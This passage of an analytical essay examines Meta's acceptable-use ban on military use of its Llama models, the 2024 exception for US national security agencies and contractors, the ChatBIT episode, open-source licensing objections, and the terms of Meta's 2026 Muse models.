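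Meta could also ask platforms that host copies of Llama to remove military versions, citing its published ban. Removal makes a model harder to find, though the leaked LLaMA spread despite Meta's takedown requests.

Cautious people are the most likely to obey the ban, and Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms can deter honest researchers while doing little to stop bad actors. Anyone who objects to Meta's terms can choose another model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the top 500 open-weight models had permissive licenses, while 17.8 percent had custom licenses with use restrictions. Standard open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache can't include a military-use ban, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids restrictions on fields of use.

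American defense contractors had more reason than most to follow Meta's terms, since they depend on government contracts and are easy to sue. When Meta gave them permission to use Llama on 4 November 2024, it exempted some of the users the ban was most likely to have deterred.

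## The opening to US national security agencies and what became of the ban

Until 4 November 2024, Meta's written rules barred everyone from using Llama for military work. After that, military users in effect needed Meta's approval. ChatBIT probably didn't cause the change, though it gave Meta a reason to hurry. The ban has outlasted Llama, but only in part. Meta released two open-weight language models in 2026, and it forbids military use of the stronger one but not the smaller one.

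### What Meta allowed

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to companies supporting their work. The 14 partners he named were six defense contractors (Anduril, Booz Allen, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI), six cloud or software companies (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake), and two consultancies (Accenture Federal Services and Deloitte).

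Meta's partners and the agencies could already get Llama's weights. People had downloaded Llama more than 350 million times by August 2024, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. The change gave the partners permission to use the model for national security work, and the agencies got help running it where they keep sensitive data. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on secure government clouds, and IBM offered it inside agencies' own data centers.

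Clegg described uses ranging from office work to something close to combat. Oracle was building a tool to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code and analyze data. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", and sold the result as Defense Llama. This last use is hard to distinguish from what the ChatBIT team hoped its chatbot would eventually do. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, made the same comparison, writing that Meta was letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

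In the post, Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law. He cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States and many of its allies support. He named no military use that would stay forbidden, such as selecting targets, which left governments to judge whether their own uses were acceptable.

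Meta could hardly have supervised how the agencies used Llama. It confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an undated help page for developers, that it can't see how anyone uses a downloaded copy, whether in the United States or China.

The post mentioned only America's "closest allies", but a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company would also share Llama with Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which together with the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In 2025 Meta extended access to more allied countries, and Llama became available to US civilian agencies. That year Meta also partnered with Anduril to build headsets for American soldiers.

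### The form of the permission

Clegg did not explain how the permission fitted with the license. His post does not mention the Acceptable Use Policy, which every user had to follow under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, the license for the newest Llama models at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) said Meta had "granted approval", while Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy.

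Meta did not need to change its public terms to open Llama to US national security agencies, because the ban is a promise that users make to Meta, and Meta can release particular users from it. It could do so in a signed agreement with each partner, in an email or, arguably, in a blog post.

On the help page, Meta invites government agencies, their partners and researchers whose planned use is "currently prohibited" to send a detailed request, which it will consider "on a case-by-case basis". The page gives no criteria, so if Meta approved one agency's logistics tool and rejected another's targeting tool, outsiders would have no rule to check the decision against. Because the page is undated, it can't show whether the original 14 partners went through this process.

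Meta kept the ban in its written policy. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), issued about five months after Clegg's post, prohibits military use in the same words as the Llama 2 policy, with no exemption for the United States or its allies. It also still prohibits work subject to ITAR, the American arms export rules, which cover much of what a company like Lockheed Martin makes.

Meta's policy prohibits a small American defense contractor from using Llama for military work, but Clegg's post seems to allow it, since the post covers companies supporting national security agencies and doesn't limit them to the 14 it names. If Meta sued, the post could help the contractor's defense. An Indian or Brazilian contractor would have no such document to cite.

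The results can look strange. Scale AI may use Llama to help plan military operations, but an electric company may not use it to help manage the grid in the city of Burlington, even with government certification. Meta gives the Burlington case as an example of its ban on running critical infrastructure, which appears in the same part of the policy as the ban on military use.

### Whether ChatBIT prompted the decision

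Reuters published its story on a Friday, and Meta announced the opening the following Monday. Meyer thought the announcement was unlikely to be purely a reaction to the story, because 14 partnerships are a lot to arrange over a weekend. Meta had slightly longer than that, since Reuters had interviewed Molly Montgomery before publishing, but probably not long enough to make much difference.

There are also signs that Meta was preparing this move before the Reuters story. On an earnings call days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government. Lockheed Martin (2024) published its own announcement on the same Monday as Clegg, quoting both companies. Its engineers had already built Llama into LMText Navigator, an in-house tool for searching and summarizing large amounts of company data, and more than 40,000 of its American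 employees were using "the capability".

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because LMText Navigator may have had many of those users before Llama was added, and the announcement gives no date for that. But building a language model into a defense company's internal software and approving it for use takes more than three days.

If Lockheed Martin was running Llama before 4 November, either Meta had approved it privately or Lockheed Martin had decided that its use fell outside Meta's ban. The second is possible, because writing code and sorting documents don't obviously present "a risk of death or bodily harm", though Lockheed Martin said the tool sped up the development of products for national security customers. Either way, the opening Meta announced in November had started earlier in practice.

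ChatBIT may still have affected the timing of the opening and how Meta argued for it. Two people with knowledge of Meta told reporters, in a story carried by Deccan Herald, that executives already feared harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had heightened those fears. Clegg does not mention ChatBIT in his post, but much of it reads as an answer to people who thought the episode proved that Llama helped China. He argues that the world will settle on some open standard for AI whether or not the United States takes part, that China is racing to supply it, and that American security therefore depends on American open models becoming the standard. Meta had made a shorter version of the same argument in its reply to Reuters on 1 November.

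Meyer concluded that the announcement was partly motivated by "the sort of reaction that followed the Reuters story". That wording is about right, because that sort of reaction predated the story. McCaul's ENFORCE Act had cleared its House committee in May, so Meta had reason to court the Pentagon months before anyone outside China had heard much about ChatBIT. Most likely, Meta planned the opening for commercial and political reasons, and ChatBIT made it more urgent. Showing that the story brought the date forward would require the partners' dated agreements or internal Meta messages from that week.

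### Approved armies and other armies

Meta's defenders can argue that it is consistent to supply one's own country and refuse its rivals, as governments routinely do with weapons. Export controls depend on the buyer as well as on what the product does, and few people think a company that sells radar to Britain must also sell it to China. Meta's first LLaMA license already excluded anyone on a government restricted-party list. American agencies also answer to courts and to Congress, and Meta knows who its partners are, so it could at least stop working with one that abused the permission.

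The practical argument is even stronger. The ban had not stopped the ChatBIT team, and American contractors were among the users most likely to obey it. While the ban applied to everyone, its main military effect may have been to keep the United States from using Llama. Someone who thinks the PLA will use open models regardless has little reason to want that result.

Critics can reply that this defends a different rule from the one Meta wrote. Meta listed military use beside guns, illegal drugs and self-harm, as something dangerous to people rather than something that might help the wrong country, and opened the policy by saying it wants everyone to use the model "safely and responsibly". A language model that invents facts is as dangerous in an American operations plan as in a Chinese one. If Meta thought in 2023 that Llama was unsafe for military work, it should have explained what had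 changed by November 2024. In his post, Clegg gives reasons of national interest rather than evidence that the model had become reliable enough. If Meta never thought Llama was unsafe for this work, the ban was a way of avoiding controversy, and the company dropped it for the customers it most wanted.

Deccan Herald noted that employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon had protested against their companies' work for the military. Meta's flat ban on military use spared it a similar dispute, but the company could not do business with the Pentagon and keep the reputation the ban gave it for long.

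These positions conflict less than they seem to. Meta was entitled to make the exception, and the exception did not legalize what the ChatBIT team had done, so Montgomery's word "unauthorized" was as accurate on 5 November as it had been on 1 November. But the exception removed Meta's stronger objection, that nobody should use Llama for military purposes, and left only the objection that the PLA was the wrong user. People who regard China's military as a threat will find that sufficient, and probably always did. It is less persuasive to anyone who hoped that AI developers would keep their models out of war altogether.

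### The open-source objection

Clegg's post used the phrase "open source" 13 times in its body, by Meyer's count. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, had rejected that description of Llama long before. Its article *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, written about Llama 2, explained that an open-source license may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. Meta's license failed both requirements, because it limited commercial use for some companies and the Acceptable Use Policy prohibited whole areas of activity. The Initiative wrote that Meta was offering "resources available to some users under some conditions".

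The Initiative justifies the rule by arguing that nobody can foresee what software will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets without anyone having to ask permission. Under Meta's terms, a developer with an unforeseen use has to write to Meta. The Initiative did not question Meta's wish to limit Llama's use for competitive reasons, but it criticized the policy for ruling out fields that could benefit society, such as work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure. It added that even a duty to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust.

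The exception for national security agencies made the label "open source" fit Llama even less well. Llama's terms already treated military work differently from other work, and Meta now also treated militaries differently depending on their country. Meta describes Llama more carefully on its help page than Clegg did. When answering whether Llama models are open source, Meta says there that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

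The definition matters because a license that met the Initiative's standard would have allowed ChatBIT. If Meta were fully open, the PLA would be as free to use the model as a hospital would be. Meyer saw the problem this creates in Washington. American export rules have treated open-source encryption software leniently when it is publicly available with no restrictions on redistribution, and Meta would like the same treatment for AI. Clegg was asking for that leniency as well as the political benefits of a national asset, but the more open a model is, the harder it is to present it as an American advantage.

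### The licenses of 2026

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 license, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. The Open Source Initiative has long approved that license. Apache 2.0 does not restrict what the model is used for, so the ChatBIT researchers could fine-tune Glimmer for military intelligence without breaking the license.

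One hosting company, Baseten, says Glimmer's use is also subject to a "usage policy." Such a policy could bind customers who accept it when they sign up for a service, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who received a copy of the weights with only the Apache license.

Glimmer's specifications suit a military better than LLaMA-13B's did. It handles images as well as text and can operate other software. Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Still, Meta gave up little by leaving out the ban. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat two models of similar size, one of them Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on only about half of the benchmarks, so the PLA has a domestic model of similar quality.

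Two months later, Meta brought the ban back with Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model comes under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" and doesn't mention military use. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that military and critical infrastructure uses are "off-limits", that products built on the model must carry a label, and that companies selling access to it need a separate agreement once their gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

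Meta keeps its best model closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities." Wang ran Scale AI when it built Defense Llama, so the decision is unlikely to reflect unease about military work as such.

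| Model | Released | Weights | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Forbidden unless Meta makes an exception |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | No restriction in the license |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Forbidden, according to Riley |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Meta controls access |

Meta now places tighter restrictions on its stronger models. This makes sense if the aim is to limit harm, and it fits Zuckerberg's view that a short lead is very valuable. But the middle step, Muse Spark Open, is the weakest. Anyone can download it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers, so only the license bars military use, as with Llama.

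The PLA also needs Muse Spark Open less than the ban might suggest. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called it the strongest American open model by some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones. In the benchmark results Riley cites, three Chinese open models beat it on a coding test, the best scoring 85 to its 76.4, while it came first on a test of using software tools.

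Few American defense contractors could build a Pentagon system on a Chinese model. Clegg's 2024 permission was for Llama, and Muse Spark Open belongs to another model family with its own license. Unless Meta has extended that permission or grants a new one, the contractors it courted in 2024 are not allowed to use Muse Spark Open, the most capable open-weight model made in the United States.
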